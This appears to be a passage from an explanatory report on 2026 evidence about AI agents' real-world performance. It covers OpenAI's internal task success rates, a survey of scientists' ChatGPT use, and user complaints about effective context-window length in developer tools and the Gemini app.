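We can roughly estimate the agents' 50 percent time horizon from these figures by assigning each group a single length near the middle of its range and fitting METR's curve. The estimated horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October. Both values lie at or beyond the edge of the data, so they give only the order of magnitude. Even so, the agents clearly became more successful at OpenAI's own work over those seven months.

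The type of task matters at least as much as its length. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users. Two people at the same company could therefore give opposite but accurate accounts of the same model if they used it for different tasks.

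These differences also make the trend harder to interpret, because the researchers changed what they delegated between March and October. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79 percent on monitoring tasks and 25 percent on coding tasks. A researcher who delegates equal numbers of each will see a success rate of 52 percent. If the researcher then learns to delegate four monitoring tasks for every coding task, the rate rises to 68 percent with no change in the model. Better models and better choices of task could both have contributed to OpenAI's figures, and the published rates don't separate the two effects.

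The way OpenAI classifies tasks adds more uncertainty. In an earlier report from September with the same main title, OpenAI said it used an AI agent to judge whether a task had succeeded and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. It also found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention. Counting every finished task therefore gives a much better impression of the agents than counting only those that needed no help.

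Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed for the November report complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of the team's staff in exchange for three months of access to the best agents. The choice was hypothetical, and METR's trial gives reason to be cautious about such estimates.

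Activity is not a good measure of output either. Grendel1209 (2026), a reader commenting on the report in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, points out that lines of code per contributor had risen about eightfold while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Computing power may limit experiments, since OpenAI names it as another constraint on research. More code could still lead to better experiments, but a line count doesn't measure their quality.

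### Scientists' use of ChatGPT

Programmers wrote most of these accounts, and their work is unusually easy for a model to check and for a company to log. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists in seven fields, including biology and physics. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages.

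After about a third of their requests, the scientists followed up to clarify, check or revise the output. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed greater expertise. This fits the complaint that models need more supervision on harder work. But follow-ups are an imperfect measure of failure, because a scientist may ask for a revision after a good first draft, or may not follow up after a bad one because they accept a wrong answer or give up and do the work by hand.

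In a survey by Liao and colleagues, 98 percent of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. All the respondents had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so the sample leaves out scientists who had tried AI and abandoned it or had never wanted it. Liao and colleagues also all work for OpenAI, at least part-time. The survey is good evidence that regular users are optimistic, but weak evidence about scientists in general.

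### Complaints about context

Some developers now deliberately end their sessions early. In *Don't trust large context windows*, a developer's blog post from May, Garrit (2026) divides the window into a "smart zone" and a "dumb zone", where the model starts to forget what the user told it. Garrit puts the boundary at around 100,000 tokens, whatever the advertised window size, and says an agent can use that many in a morning. Garrit prefers to start a new session with a specification written by hand, arguing that automatic compaction comes too late because the model has to write the summary when it is already performing badly.

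The 100,000-token figure comes from a video, not from measurements of Garrit's own sessions. The post cites RULER and Chroma's context-rot study in support, which tested models from 2024 and the first half of 2025. No single boundary fits later results. On LOCA-bench, agents became much less accurate well before 100,000 tokens, but by the time Garrit wrote, some models did well on MRCR at several times that length.

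A developer who always restarts at 100,000 tokens will also never find out whether a newer model does better beyond that point. Because of habits like this, people can keep complaining about a problem after it has been fixed. They can miss other improvements if they give a new model only the small tasks that an older one could manage.

Restarting may still be sensible because a written specification preserves the instructions about how to work and what to leave alone, which automatic summaries tend to lose. A developer could get better results from restarting even with a model that reads a million tokens perfectly, and might wrongly conclude that the model's attention had been the problem. To check, the developer could add the same specification to the long session without restarting.

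Users of Google's Gemini app reported a more extreme problem. *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to* (Simons, 2026) describes complaints from subscribers to plans that Google advertises with a window of up to a million tokens. One user said the app could take in a huge file with the first message, but estimated that its memory of the conversation then shrank to about 16,000 tokens, or 25 to 30 messages, which would be less than 2 percent of the advertised window. Google had not yet replied to Simons's questions.

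Other users said that Google's AI Studio, a website aimed at developers, provided the full context window. If they are right, the app was limiting what the model received, which to a user looks the same as a model that handles long text poorly. A company can limit the input to save money, since long conversations use a lot of expensive memory.

A user can tell the two apart by copying the whole conversation into AI Studio and asking the same model the same question there. If the model answers correctly, the app was probably leaving out the earlier messages. If it still fails, the user can paste in only the relevant passage. A correct answer then would mean that the model can use the information but fails to find it in a long conversation, as Gemini 3.1 Pro often did near a million tokens on MRCR. A better model would help with this second problem, but not with an app that leaves out messages.
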